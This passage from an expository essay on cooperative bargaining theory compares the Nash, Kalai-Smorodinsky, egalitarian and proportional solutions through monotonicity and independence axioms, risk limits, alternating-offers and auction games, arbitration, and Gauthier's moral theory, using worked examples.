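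The egalitarian solution also has a weakness when the feasible set has flat edges. If Ana can get up to 2 and Ben up to 1, and both can get their maximum at once, the solution is (1, 1), although (2, 1) would be better for Ana and no worse for Ben. No strongly monotonic rule can always avoid this kind of waste. A rule that did would have to pick (2, 1) from this rectangle and (1, 2) from its mirror image. The convex hull of the two rectangles contains both of them, so strong monotonicity would require at least (2, 2) there. That is impossible, because no point in the hull has a sum above 3.

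Kalai's theorem covers every fixed ratio, not just equality. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, gives a version of it that Roth improved. A rule is proportional if and only if it satisfies the following conditions:

- IIA
- individual monotonicity
- every player gains something from the agreement
- multiplying both players' utilities by the same number multiplies their payoffs by that number (homogeneity)
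- small changes in the set never make the solution jump (continuity)

Carvalho shows that continuity follows from the other four axioms if the edge of the set never runs parallel to an axis. Without homogeneity, the line could bend, because any fixed curve along which both players' utilities rise also gives a strongly monotonic rule.

If some agreements are removed but the one a proportional rule chose remains, that agreement is still the highest on the line, so the rule chooses it again. A proportional rule therefore satisfies both of the axioms that divided Nash's solution from the KS solution, independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity. The two axioms conflict only when scale invariance is also required.

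Kalai also characterised the proportional solutions by a condition on negotiations that proceed in steps. The players first agree on an outcome from part of the set, then bargain over the whole set, with the first agreement standing if they fail to reach another. The condition requires the final outcome to be the same as if they had bargained over the whole set at once. Proportional rules satisfy it because both rounds divide the gains in the same proportions.

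Under the KS rule, the outcome can depend on whether Ana and Ben bargain in stages. If they agree on the lake before they hear of the sailing trip, and the lake becomes their fallback, the outcome is (1, 1), because no later agreement can make one of them better off without making the other worse off. If they bargain over both outings at once, the outcome is (4/3, 2/3). Ben would therefore want to settle early, and Ana would want to wait. Nash's rule has the same problem. Settling S₁ before moving on to S₂ leads to about (0.79, 0.76), while bargaining over S₂ directly leads to (1, 0.7).

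### The price: comparing utilities between people

In the first Sunday problem, the park was worth 8 to Ana, the cinema 6 and the museum 2, while Ben's values were 2, 5 and 6. The egalitarian solution gives each of them 5.2, through a lottery with probability 4/5 for the cinema and 1/5 for the museum. But the scale of Ana's numbers was arbitrary. If we double them all, the egalitarian solution gives the cinema probability 2/9 and the museum 7/9, so Ana does worse only because we wrote down larger numbers for her.

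Kıbrıs makes the same point with the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country. Doubling the Union's utility raises the egalitarian tariff from 1/2 to 2/3.

So a proportional rule makes sense only if the units of the two scales have a meaning beyond each person's own choices among lotteries. The ratio of gains then acts as an exchange rate between the scales. Their zeros do not matter, since the rule depends only on gains over disagreement. Peters (1992), in *Monotonicity properties*, points out that strong monotonicity needs at least the assumption that each person keeps the same scale in every problem. Otherwise a difference between someone's payoffs in two problems could reflect only a change of units.

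Kalai's theorem can also serve as an argument for comparing utility between people. Anyone who accepts its axioms is already using an exchange rate between people's utilities, whether they intended to or not. On this view, the comparison follows from wanting monotonicity and is not an extra assumption. *Disagreement point monotonicity* likewise holds that anyone who adopts the egalitarian solution must accept such comparisons, even if they are only implicit in other assumptions. People also make these comparisons in everyday life. Parents deciding which child's wish to grant, for example, do not usually think it is meaningless to ask which child cares more.

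*Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extended the idea to games in which smaller groups of players can also cooperate. Its principle is that people who cooperate should get equal compensation for doing so, measured in utilities that can be compared between them. Given some other weak axioms, the rules that follow this principle are again the only monotonic ones.

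The objection is that someone who thinks comparisons of utility between people have no meaning can take the theorem as a reason to reject strong monotonicity. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023), which borrows Nash's axiom to design a measure of scientists' citations, states this position. If it means nothing to say that Sarah received more utility than Jordi did, then the sizes of their units are unrelated, and an arbitrator who sets a ratio of 1 to 1 does not thereby treat them equally. The construction of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility cannot settle the ratio either. Parents do make such comparisons, but this shows only that they need some exchange rate, not that there is a correct one.

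Perhaps the scale can come from what the numbers in a bargaining problem measure. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch 2012) distinguishes two views of these numbers. The Nash and KS solutions assume that they are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which describe one person's preferences and can't be compared between people. The egalitarian solution assumes that they stand for something concrete, such as willingness to pay. If Ana would pay 20 euros for an outing and Ben would pay 10, the two numbers are in the same units and can be compared. But this doesn't show that equal numbers are fair, because an equal gain in money isn't always an equal gain in well-being, as Bernoulli's example of the rich man and the pauper shows.

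Making utilities comparable does not guarantee monotonicity either. *Rational Bargaining* drops scale invariance for cases where utilities measure willingness to pay, and arrives at the utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of the players' utilities. The utilitarian solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) in S₁ to (1, 0.7) in S₂, just as Nash's does.

### Three or more players

In *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979), Roth proved that with three or more players, no rule combines Pareto optimality and symmetry with even the weakest form of monotonicity discussed so far, which applies only when the set grows but everyone's best possible utility stays the same. Pareto optimality here means the full version, in which no player can gain without another losing.

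Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only seat left on a boat, and Carla wants to spend the day at a spa, which doesn't affect the other two. Each values their wish at 1 and everything else at 0. With lotteries over the seat, the possible agreements are those in which Ana's and Ben's utilities add up to at most 1 and Carla's is at most 1. Pareto optimality therefore requires Carla to get 1.

Now a second boat seat becomes available, but only if Carla gives up the spa to drive Ana and Ben to the harbour. The players can reach any agreement in which each gets at most 1 and the three utilities add up to at most 2. This set contains the old one, and everyone's best possible utility is still 1. The new set is also symmetric, so Pareto optimality and symmetry give each player 2/3. Carla's utility falls from 1 to 2/3, which restricted monotonicity forbids.

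The proof does not use scale invariance, so making utilities comparable does not help. Nash's solution extends easily to any number of players, but it too gives Carla 1 before the change and 2/3 after.

The KS rule keeps restricted monotonicity and gives up Pareto optimality. In the first problem, the line to the ideal point (1, 1, 1) leaves the set at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), so Carla spends only half her day at the spa, though a full day would take nothing from Ana or Ben. With two players this could not happen, because adding a small chance of the other player's favourite agreement would make both better off. Here Ana and Ben want the same seat, so no lottery can give both of them more than 1/2. The loss can be larger if players cannot throw utility away. In Roth's version of the example, the only feasible point on the line is (0, 0, 0), so the KS rule leaves everyone with the disagreement payoff.

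Imai repaired the KS solution in 1983 by applying its principle repeatedly. Imai's solution scales utilities so that each player's best possible gain is 1, then makes the smallest scaled gain as large as possible. Among the agreements that achieve this, it makes the second smallest as large as possible, and so on. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives a three-player example in which the KS solution picks (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), although (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) is also possible. Imai's solution picks the latter. With two players, the two solutions coincide.

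Imai's solution is Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale invariant, so by Roth's theorem it must violate restricted monotonicity. In the boat example, it gives Carla her full day at the spa, but only 2/3 of it when the options grow. Imai kept individual monotonicity only for problems that are comparable in a certain sense. With three or more players, the repaired KS solution is therefore open to the same objection as Nash's.

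### The KS rule and its own objection

Defenders of Nash's solution can reply that the KS rule fails by the standard that Kalai and Smorodinsky applied to Nash. The sailing trip makes the case for them, because Ben loses under the KS rule and not under Nash's. But this depends on how much Ana likes sailing. Suppose the trip is worth M to her and still 0 to Ben. His payoff is then as follows:

| Value of the trip to Ana (M) | KS | Nash | Egalitarian |
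|---|---|---|---|
| No trip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1 |

When M is greater than 2, Ben loses under Nash's rule as well, though less than under the KS rule. Under both rules his payoff approaches 1/2 as M grows. The egalitarian solution protects him completely, but Ana gets nothing from the trip, no matter how much it is worth to her. At M = 10, going sailing would give her 9 more and Ben 1 less. An egalitarian cannot dismiss this comparison as meaningless, because the egalitarian solution already assumes that their units are comparable.

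How much the reply hurts the KS rule depends on why one accepted individual monotonicity. If the reason was that nobody should have an incentive to suppress good options, the sailing trip counts against the rule, because Ben has an incentive to suppress it. That reason favors a proportional rule. If the reason was that player 1 had no claim to set against player 2's, the KS rule is consistent with it. Player 1's best possible utility in S₂ was the same as before, but Ana's has doubled, so she has a claim to set against Ben's. At the lake she would get half of her best possible utility while Ben got all of his.

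The reply does not support Nash's solution. When the options grow but one player's best possible utility stays the same, the other player can lose under Nash's rule but never under the KS rule. Every weakly Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant rule makes someone lose in some cases, so those who want to keep these properties have to decide which losses they can accept.

The rules are hard to rank by how monotonic they are. In the paper on bridging the gap between the two solutions, Rachmilevitch lets the set with the sailing trip grow until it fills the rectangle with corner (2, 1). Both rules then pick (2, 1). Player 1 gains 1 under Nash's rule and only 2/3 under the KS rule, so by this measure the KS rule is the less monotonic of the two. The gain under the KS rule is smaller only because that rule already gave player 1 more before the set grew.

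## The defence from bargaining strength

Defenders of Nash's solution reply to the 1975 example that the change from S₁ to S₂ improves player 2's prospects but also means that player 2 loses far less by giving way. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, calls the claim that player 2's bargaining position has improved "certainly false as a general proposition".

Suppose the players are considering an agreement that gives player 1 a utility of 0.75. Player 2 then gets 0.75 in S₁ and 0.775 in S₂. If player 1 asks for 0.80 instead, player 2's utility falls to 0.60 in S₁ but only to 0.76 in S₂. Beyond 0.75, player 2 loses three units in S₁ for each unit player 1 gains, but only 0.3 units in S₂, and so has much less reason to resist in S₂. In the story of the outings, Ben had good reason to fight a lottery that included the football match when the match was worth nothing to him, but he hardly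 minds such a lottery once the match is worth 0.7 to him.

For each unit that player 2 gains, player 1 loses about the same amount in both problems, three units in S₁ (to the left of the corner) and 3.3 units in S₂. Both players therefore have equally strong reasons to stand firm at the corner in S₁, while in S₂ only player 1 has a reason that strong.

These comparisons also hold in percentages, so they don't depend on the arbitrary units of the two utility scales. At the corner of S₁, if either player gains 1%, the other loses 3%. At the KS solution of S₂, where both get 0.77, player 2 loses only 0.3% if player 1 gains 1%, but player 1 loses 3.3% if player 2 gains 1%. Nash's solution is the only agreement at which neither player can gain a small percentage while the other loses a smaller one, since such a change would raise the product.

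### Risk limits

In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a way to measure how firmly a bargainer can hold to a proposal. John Harsanyi later revived the idea and built a theory of bargaining on it. Suppose each player has made a proposal, and player 1 must either accept player 2's proposal or hold out for their own and risk a breakdown. Player 1's risk limit is the highest chance of breakdown at which player 1 would still hold out.

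If player 1 claims p, the other side offers c, and breakdown is worth 0, then holding out with a chance r of breakdown is worth (1 − r)p to player 1. This equals c when r = 1 − c/p, which is the highest risk of breakdown player 1 would accept rather than take the offer. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) use this formula in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*. Because this limit is a probability, it does not depend on the unit of a player's utility, so we can compare the two players' limits without comparing their utilities.

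Zeuthen's rule is that the player with the lower limit gives way. Here it is applied to one pair of proposals in each problem:

| Problem | Player 1 proposes | Player 2 proposes | Player 1's limit | Player 2's limit | Who yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.17 | 0.60 | Player 1 |
| S₂ | (1, 0.7) | (0.75, 0.775) | 0.25 | 0.097 | Player 2 |

In S₁, player 2 has an offer of 0.3 and would accept a 60% chance of breakdown to get 0.75 instead. In S₂, player 2 has an offer of 0.7 and could gain only 0.075 more by holding out, so player 2 would not accept even a 10% chance of losing everything. The economist Rasmusen gives a similar intuition for a pie-splitting model, where the player with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less incentive to be tough.

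### Why the concessions end at the largest product

Let player 1 propose (x₁, y₁) and player 2 propose (x₂, y₂), with each player asking for more than the other offers. Player 1's limit is 1 − x₂/x₁ and player 2's is 1 − y₁/y₂. Player 1's limit is lower when x₂/x₁ > y₁/y₂, and multiplying both sides by x₁y₂ gives x₂y₂ > x₁y₁. So the player whose proposal has the smaller product gives way.

A player who gives way need not accept the other's proposal at once. It is enough to make a new proposal with a larger product than the other's, which puts the other player under pressure in turn. A possible course of the talks in S₁ is:

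| Player 1's proposal | Player 2's proposal | Products | Limits | Who yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.85) | 0.27 and 0.38 | 0.50 and 0.65 | Player 1 |
| (0.84, 0.48) | (0.45, 0.85) | 0.40 and 0.38 | 0.46 and 0.44 | Player 2 |
| (0.84, 0.48) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.40 and 0.48 | 0.29 and 0.40 | Player 1 |
| (0.78, 0.66) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.51 and 0.48 | 0.23 and 0.18 | Player 2 |
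| (0.78, 0.66) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.51 and 0.56 | 0.04 and 0.12 | Player 1 |

Each concession produces a proposal with a higher product than any before it. A player who proposes the agreement with the largest product never has the lower limit, and so never has to concede. If concessions do not become vanishingly small, the talks must therefore end at Nash's solution or within one step of it. In S₂, the agreement player 1 likes best, (1, 0.7), also has the largest product, so player 1 can open with it and wait for player 2 to concede.

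The weak point of this argument is the rule, since it is not obvious why a rational player with the lower limit must yield. Harsanyi's simplest model has two stages. Both players name their demands, and if these clash, they simultaneously decide whether to hold out or give way. If both hold out they get nothing, and if both give way each gets what the other offered. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, note that the second stage has three equilibria, meaning pairs of plans in which neither player would gain by changing only their own plan. With the S₂ proposals in the first table, player 1 holds out and player 2 gives way in one equilibrium, and the reverse happens in another. In the third, each decides at random, with player 1 holding out 9.7% of the time and player 2 25% of the time. Harsanyi needed Zeuthen's rule, supported by further principles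 of rationality, to choose among the three.

Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, also criticise the original model for treating the two parties asymmetrically, because the party whose decision it examines has different options from the other party. Binmore calls the rule obsolete but defends the solution it leads to.

Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn give a better reason for the player with the lower limit to yield. Suppose that each player can commit to a certain chance of walking out if the other insists on their own claim, and that the player who commits to the smaller chance gets to make the proposal. In S₂, if player 1 commits to a 15% chance, insisting on 0.775 is worth 0.85 × 0.775, or about 0.66, to player 2, who does better to accept 0.7. The same threat from player 2 would not work, because insisting on 1 would be worth 0.85 to player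 1, more than the 0.75 that player 2 offers. Player 2 would have to threaten a chance of at least 25%, while player 1 needs to threaten only 9.7%, so player 1 gets to make the proposal.

### Alternating offers

Another line of research does not use Zeuthen's rule. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. Rubinstein's players settle because delay makes them worse off. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, also considered players who do not mind waiting but know that the talks may break down after any refusal. This version suits S₁ and S₂, because the utilities in those problems come from choices among lotteries.

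The players' plans must be optimal at every point the talks could reach, including points they never reach. Game theorists call this subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it rules out empty threats. Player 2 might vow to refuse anything below 0.75, but player 1 can ignore the vow if player 2 would do better to accept 0.7 when offered it.

Let p be the chance that the talks collapse after a refusal, in which case both players get 0. Otherwise, the player who refused makes the next proposal. A proposer therefore needs to offer the other player only 1 − p times what that player would get from their own next proposal. With p = 10%, player 1 proposes (0.769, 0.692) in S₁ and player 2 proposes (0.692, 0.769). If player 2 refuses 0.692, they have a 90% chance of getting 0.769, which is worth 0.692. Refusing gains nothing, so the players agree on the first proposal.

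In S₂ player 1 proposes (1, 0.7) and player 2 proposes (0.9, 0.73). Player 2 has to offer 0.9 because player 1 could refuse and then have a 90% chance of getting 1. Player 1's offer of 0.7 is above the minimum player 2 would accept, because refusing would give player 2 a 90% chance of getting 0.73, which is worth only 0.657. Player 1 could therefore offer player 2 less than 0.7 if any agreement gave player 1 more than 1.

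The proposals for different chances of breakdown are:

| Chance of breakdown | S₁: player 1 proposes | S₁: player 2 proposes | S₂: player 1 proposes | S₂: player 2 proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.857, 0.429) | (0.429, 0.857) | (1, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.85) |
| 10% | (0.769, 0.692) | (0.692, 0.769) | (1, 0.7) | (0.9, 0.73) |
| 1% | (0.752, 0.744) | (0.744, 0.752) | (1, 0.7) | (0.99, 0.703) |
| Towards 0 | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.7) | (1, 0.7) |

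As the chance of breakdown, p, goes to zero, the two players' proposals in each problem converge to Nash's solution. Call player 1's proposal (u₁, u₂) and player 2's (v₁, v₂). If each player offers the other only the minimum the other will accept, then v₁ = (1 − p)u₁ and u₂ = (1 − p)v₂. Both u₁u₂ and v₁v₂ then equal (1 − p)u₁v₂, so the two proposals have the same product. They lie on the frontier on opposite sides of the agreement with the largest product. As p shrinks they move together, and they can meet only at that agreement. In S₂ player 1 offers more than the minimum, so the products differ, but the proposals still converge to (1, 0.7).

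Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved that the result holds in general, both for the risk of breakdown and for impatience. In each model the equilibrium is unique and approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, provided that the utilities reflect this pressure and the disagreement point is the right one. Binmore shows that impatience leads to the weighted version of Nash's rule, which gives the more patient player more bargaining power. Even with this weighting, player 2 loses by the change from S₁ to S₂ as long as neither player's discount rate is more than three times the other's.

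Player 2 loses only if the chance of breakdown is small enough. If player 1 makes the first offer and the chance is 10%, player 2 gets 0.692 in S₁ and 0.70 in S₂, a slight gain from the better prospects. Player 2 loses when the chance is below about 9%. If player 2 makes the first offer, player 2 loses at any chance below two thirds.

Binmore argues for concentrating on the case in which the pressure is negligible. Alternating-offers bargaining has some arbitrary rules, such as who goes first and how long a player must wait before answering. A player who has just refused an offer would want to make a counter-offer immediately, so the natural case is the one with almost no gap between offers. The advantage of going first then disappears, and neither player has an obvious motive to break the rules.

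### Games that lead to the KS solution

If a plausible game were enough to justify a solution, the KS solution would have a claim as well. Moulin's *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (1984) describes a game that begins with an auction. Each player bids a probability, and the higher bidder makes a proposal. The other player can accept it or make a counter-proposal. If the higher bidder accepts the counter-proposal, a lottery carries it out with the probability that the higher bidder bid. Otherwise, or if the higher bidder refuses, both players get nothing.

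A player who loses the auction can therefore reject the proposal and demand their best possible gain, which they will get with the probability that the winner bid. To avoid a rejection, the winner must offer the loser at least that fraction of this gain, so in effect the players bid on how much to leave each other. If player 1 wins in S₂ with a bid of 0.70, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0.70. Player 2 would do better to win with a bid of 0.75, since player 2 would then get 0.775 and player 1 would get 0.75. Player 1 would then do better to win with 0.76, and so on until the bids reach 0.769. At that level both players get 0.769 whoever wins, which is the KS solution. In S₁ the bids stop at 0.75.

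Binmore objects that the rules are unnatural, because it is unclear who organised the game, where the referee came from and what makes the players obey. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that auctioning "fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining in the usual sense.

*Nash demand game and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (Anbarci and Boyd, 2011) starts from a game that Nash published in 1953, rather than from an auction. In Nash's game, the players make their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Every agreement on the frontier at which both players gain is an equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would get less. Nash assumed that the players are slightly unsure where the frontier lies, and showed that the equilibria with a chance of agreement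 then lie close to the point where the product of the players' gains is largest.

The reason is again how much each player would lose by conceding. At the KS solution of S₂, the demands move less than a third as far towards the frontier when player 1 asks for 1% more as when player 2 does, so player 1 can raise their demand with less risk of a clash.

Anbarci and Boyd changed what happens when the demands clash. With probability p, chance picks one of the two demands to take effect, and with probability 1 − p both players get nothing. Anbarci and Boyd found that the KS solution is always the most robust equilibrium of this game, and that no general ranking of the other solutions is possible.

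We can check this in S₂. Suppose the players expect a particular agreement, and one of them considers demanding more. The chance of a clash is the same however much more they demand, so they should demand their best possible utility, which is 1. If the agreement would give them m, the larger demand is worth (p/2)(1 + m), because each demand takes effect with probability p/2. Sticking to the agreement is better as long as p is at most 2m/(1 + m). At Nash's solution, (1, 0.7), player 2 is more tempted to depart, and does so when p exceeds about 0.82. At the KS solution, neither player departs until p exceeds about 0.87. When p is between these two values, the KS solution is an equilibrium and Nash's is not.

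The philosopher David Gauthier reached the KS solution by another route in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which Binmore criticises at length. Gauthier's bargainers first claim the most they could get, then measure each concession as a fraction of the claim. In Gauthier's view, rational bargainers make the larger of the two fractions as small as possible. In S₂ Nash's solution requires player 1 to concede nothing and player 2 to concede 30%, while the KS solution requires 23% from each. These fractions are the players' risk limits when both claim their maximum, so Gauthier and Zeuthen used the same measure but differed on whether claims should stay at the maximum.

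Gauthier's defence was that nobody can expect a rational person to make a concession that they would not make themselves. Binmore replies that the meaning of "concession" changes during this argument. The players are also in different positions in S₂. If they give up the same fraction, they lose equally, but player 1's concession benefits player 2 much less than player 2's benefits player 1.

### How much depends on the procedure

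Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn obtained both solutions from the game in which players commit to a chance of walking out. The players first make claims, then choose these chances, and the player with the smaller chance proposes a compromise. If players cannot revise their claims, the result is Nash's solution, because a player who claims too much is easier to beat. If they can revise them freely, they have no reason to hold back, so both claim their maximum and the result is the KS solution. Adding ultimatums to alternating offers leads to an agreement strictly between the two solutions whenever they differ. In S₂ Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's condition gives about (0.90, 0.73), so player 2 still gets less than in S₁.

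Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, reached a similar conclusion without modelling the talks. In the model, two people share a dollar under a social norm, and each can try to grab more than the norm allows. If the attempt fails, cooperation ends and the person who tried gets nothing. Tatur asks which division a society can sustain at the lowest cost.

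In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a risk-averse candidate country, the tariff t is the candidate's share, and the utilities are 1 − t for the EU and √t for the candidate. If every attempt to get more than the norm gives, large or small, has the same chance of failure, anyone who breaks the norm will try to take everything. To prevent this, the chance of failure must be at least 42% at Nash's tariff of 1/3, but only 38% at the KS tariff of 0.38, the lowest for any tariff.

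Suppose that the chance of failure starts at zero and rises with the size of the grab. Each side is then tempted to take slightly more than its share, and the temptation depends on the percentage gain from a small increase. At the Nash tariff of 1/3, an extra 0.01 raises either side's utility by about 1.5%, so the chance of failure must rise by at least 1.5 percentage points for each 0.01. At the KS tariff, the Union is more tempted than the candidate, and the chance must rise by about 1.6 points. Nash's solution is therefore the easiest to enforce, because it requires the smallest rise in the chance of failure. Other assumptions about the penalty for breaking the norm lead to an equal split. Tatur's theorem gives the full range of divisions that could be easiest to enforce under some way of enforcing norms, and in this example it runs from a tariff of about 0.29 to one of 0.50.

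The outcome depends on the procedure, and in these models it depends mainly on what a player can gain by holding out. In alternating offers, a player who refuses can ask for anything, but the other player can refuse in turn, so a player does best to ask for only a little more. The outcome therefore depends on the slope of the frontier near the agreement, which differs between S₁ and S₂. In Moulin's auction, Anbarci and Boyd's game and Tatur's model with a fixed chance of failure, a player who holds out can win everything at once, so the outcome depends on the players' best possible utilities, which are the same in S₁ and S₂.

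Nash's solution seems to describe ordinary haggling better, because the other side can usually refuse again. The KS solution fits better where one side can seize the whole prize, for instance by running off with goods that both have paid for. Binmore denies that any bargaining solution is right in every context. To argue against Kalai and Smorodinsky, he needs only one reasonable procedure in which better prospects leave a player with less, and alternating offers provide it. The monotonicity axiom may still hold for other procedures, but it can't be a general law of how rational people bargain.

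### Yielding and deserving

The defence does not answer the complaint that player 2 deserves better. Binmore agrees that Nash's solution has no merit as an ethical concept, because ethical decisions need comparisons of utility between people, which Nash's axioms exclude. He judges the solution only by whether it correctly predicts what self-interested players would do. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein likewise say that their theory has little bearing on what a just agreement would be.

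Player 2 is weak in S₂ because player 2 does not much mind giving way, and it is hard to see why someone who is easy to satisfy should get less. One could argue on grounds of fairness that player 2 ought to give way, since moving from the KS solution to Nash's gives player 1 30% more and player 2 only 9% less, but the bargaining models do not support that argument.

The defence makes the complaint about incentives more serious, because if it is right, Ben's reason to call off his friend holds wherever rational people bargain freely. An arbitrator could remove that reason by imposing the KS solution, but Ana would refuse arbitration unless something obliged her to accept it, since she would get a utility of only 0.77 from the arbitrator and can expect close to 1 from bargaining with Ben directly.

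## The defence of independence of irrelevant alternatives

The argument from bargaining strength explains why player 2 might settle for less in S₂. But no rule can satisfy both IIA and individual monotonicity along with the three axioms that Nash's rule and the KS rule share, so anyone who recommends Nash's rule for every problem must also explain why they keep IIA rather than individual monotonicity.

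IIA needs a defence because it leads to player 2's loss. The Nash solution selects (1, 0.7) in the larger triangle that contains S₂, so IIA requires it to select (1, 0.7) in S₂ too. Cutting the triangle down to S₂ halves player 1's maximum payoff, from 2 to 1, but reduces player 2's by less than a third, from 1.4 to 1. Under IIA, this difference cannot affect the agreement.

### Only nearby agreements matter

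Thomson (2022) notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Nash himself expressed misgivings about the axiom in 1953. Thomson prefers the name "contraction independence", because calling the axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives" presupposes that the removed agreements are irrelevant.

Nash also gave the main argument for the axiom, which Thomson sets out in an introduction quoted in *Independence and Implementation* (2011). Bargainers seldom know exactly which agreements are available, and a proposed compromise competes only with similar ones. Nash called this localisation, meaning that the solution depends only on the shape of the frontier near it.

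Nash's rule has this property. Suppose an agreement N has the highest product among the agreements close to it, but some distant agreement P has a higher product. The players could then mix N with a small chance of P. The result would lie close to N and have a higher product, by the same reasoning that showed the maximum to be unique. So if no nearby agreement has a higher product than N, no distant one does either, and players who have compared N with small changes to it don't need to explore the rest of the set.

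The KS rule works differently, as Ana and Ben's outings show. When the football match is worth 0.7 to Ben, the KS agreement is a lottery with a 77% chance of the match and a 23% chance of the concert, which is worth 0.77 to each of them. Now suppose the concert hall allots its tickets by ballot, and the couple's chance of winning is one third. They can still arrange a 23% chance of the concert, and every agreement close to that one is still possible. But the most that Ben can get has fallen from 1 to 0.8, so the KS agreement moves to about (0.91, 0.73), and the chance of the concert falls to 9%. Under Nash's rule they go to the match for certain, with or without the ballot.

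If Ana and Ben do not know whether there will be a ballot, they can't apply the KS rule, but they can apply Nash's. This practical advantage does not support the axiom within Nash's own 1950 model, where the players are fully informed. Thomson grants that a theorist should perhaps model the missing information explicitly, but defends the axiom as a simple way to express the idea.

Binmore offers a reason for IIA that does not depend on ignorance. The argument concerns a bargaining game in which each player has a fixed list of strategies and a fixed rule assigns a pair of payoffs to each pair of strategies. The players receive those payoffs if they are possible and the disagreement payoffs otherwise. Suppose the equilibrium outcome is n, and some agreements other than n are then removed. A player who departs from the equilibrium now gets either the same payoff as before or the disagreement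 payoff, so departing still gains nothing. If the game never has more than one equilibrium worth considering, the outcome must still be n, as IIA requires.

Binmore admits that this is "a lot of supposing". When the players know exactly where the frontier is, Nash's demand game has many equilibria, and the argument does not rule out the players moving from one to another after the cut. The argument also does not cover Moulin's auction, which leads to the KS solution. Nobody in that auction gets the loser's favourite agreement, but removing it weakens the loser's threat to claim it and so changes the winner's offer. Distant agreements are therefore irrelevant only under procedures in which neither player can credibly threaten to claim them.

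### Arbitrators

Binmore limits the axiom to predicting what self-interested bargainers will do. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* (1999) quotes a 1992 textbook in which Binmore wrote that some authors misunderstand Nash's motives and treat the axioms as criteria for fair arbitration. Binmore added that other axiom systems do make sense for that purpose.

For arbitration, this leaves unanswered Luce and Raiffa's example, in which a cut reduces only player 2's possibilities. An arbitrator can look at the whole set at once and need not move from one proposal to the next. Thomson points out that IIA applies even when a cut removes only agreements that are better than the solution for one particular player and worse for the other. It is hard to see why a fair arbitrator should ignore such a cut.

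People do use Nash's axioms for arbitration. Mariotti names books by Myerson, by Young, and by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green that describe them as properties of a fair arbitrator's choices. Binmore traces the practice to Raiffa's 1953 paper, which compared several sets of axioms as candidates for a fair scheme.

Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, raises a different objection, that Nash's axioms lead to one agreement if the players count their gains over disagreement and to another if they count what they sacrifice relative to the ideal point. Nalebuff restricts IIA to remove this discrepancy. Once each player's best possible gain is set to 1, any rule that gives the same answer from both perspectives must choose an agreement between the one with the largest total gain and the one with equal gains. In S₁ both of these are (0.75, 0.75). In S₂ they are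 (1, 0.7), the Nash solution, and (0.77, 0.77), the KS solution, so Nalebuff's condition does not decide between the two solutions.

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite posed an arbitration problem in which the choice of rule makes a large difference. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet in neighbouring rooms. In the utilities that Luce and Raiffa gave the problem, an evening when both play is worth 1 to Luke and 2 to Matthew. An evening when only Luke plays is worth 7 to Luke and 3 to Matthew, and one when only Matthew plays is worth 4 to Luke and 10 to Matthew. If they don't agree, both play every evening. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, Nash's rule lets Luke play alone on one evening in 14 and Matthew on the other 13. The KS rule lets Luke play alone on 4 evenings in 11, which gives each of them about 68% of their best possible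 gain.

### Gauthier's changing view

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, applied a rule like the KS rule to ethics. He held that justice is a rational disposition to cooperate, and that its content comes from an ideal bargain among all the people concerned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his principle of minimax relative concession, which minimizes the largest relative concession, can differ from the KS rule when there are three or more people.

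Gauthier later gave up this view. Mariotti reports in a footnote that, judging by a 1993 volume Gauthier edited with Robert Sugden, Gauthier had come to see Nash's solution as the better candidate for an agreement that is both rational and fair. Uzan-Milofsky's doctoral thesis, *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006), also dates the break to 1993, when Gauthier stopped defending the 1986 book, having already abandoned several of its key points.

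Gauthier's shift to Nash's solution did not last. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he went on to replace the bargainers with people who deliberate together, and gave up the language of utility and maximisation. In a later article he again proposed the 1986 principle, now called maximin proportionate gain, as a principle of distributive justice, but no longer based it on the orthodox theory of rational choice. The 1993 statement therefore gives Nash's solution little support.

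### One ranking for two people

Economists infer a shopper's preferences from what the shopper chooses out of different sets of affordable goods. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, applied the same method to bargainers. They proved that a rule satisfies IIA exactly when it always chooses the agreement that beats every other one in the set under some fixed way of comparing agreements in pairs.

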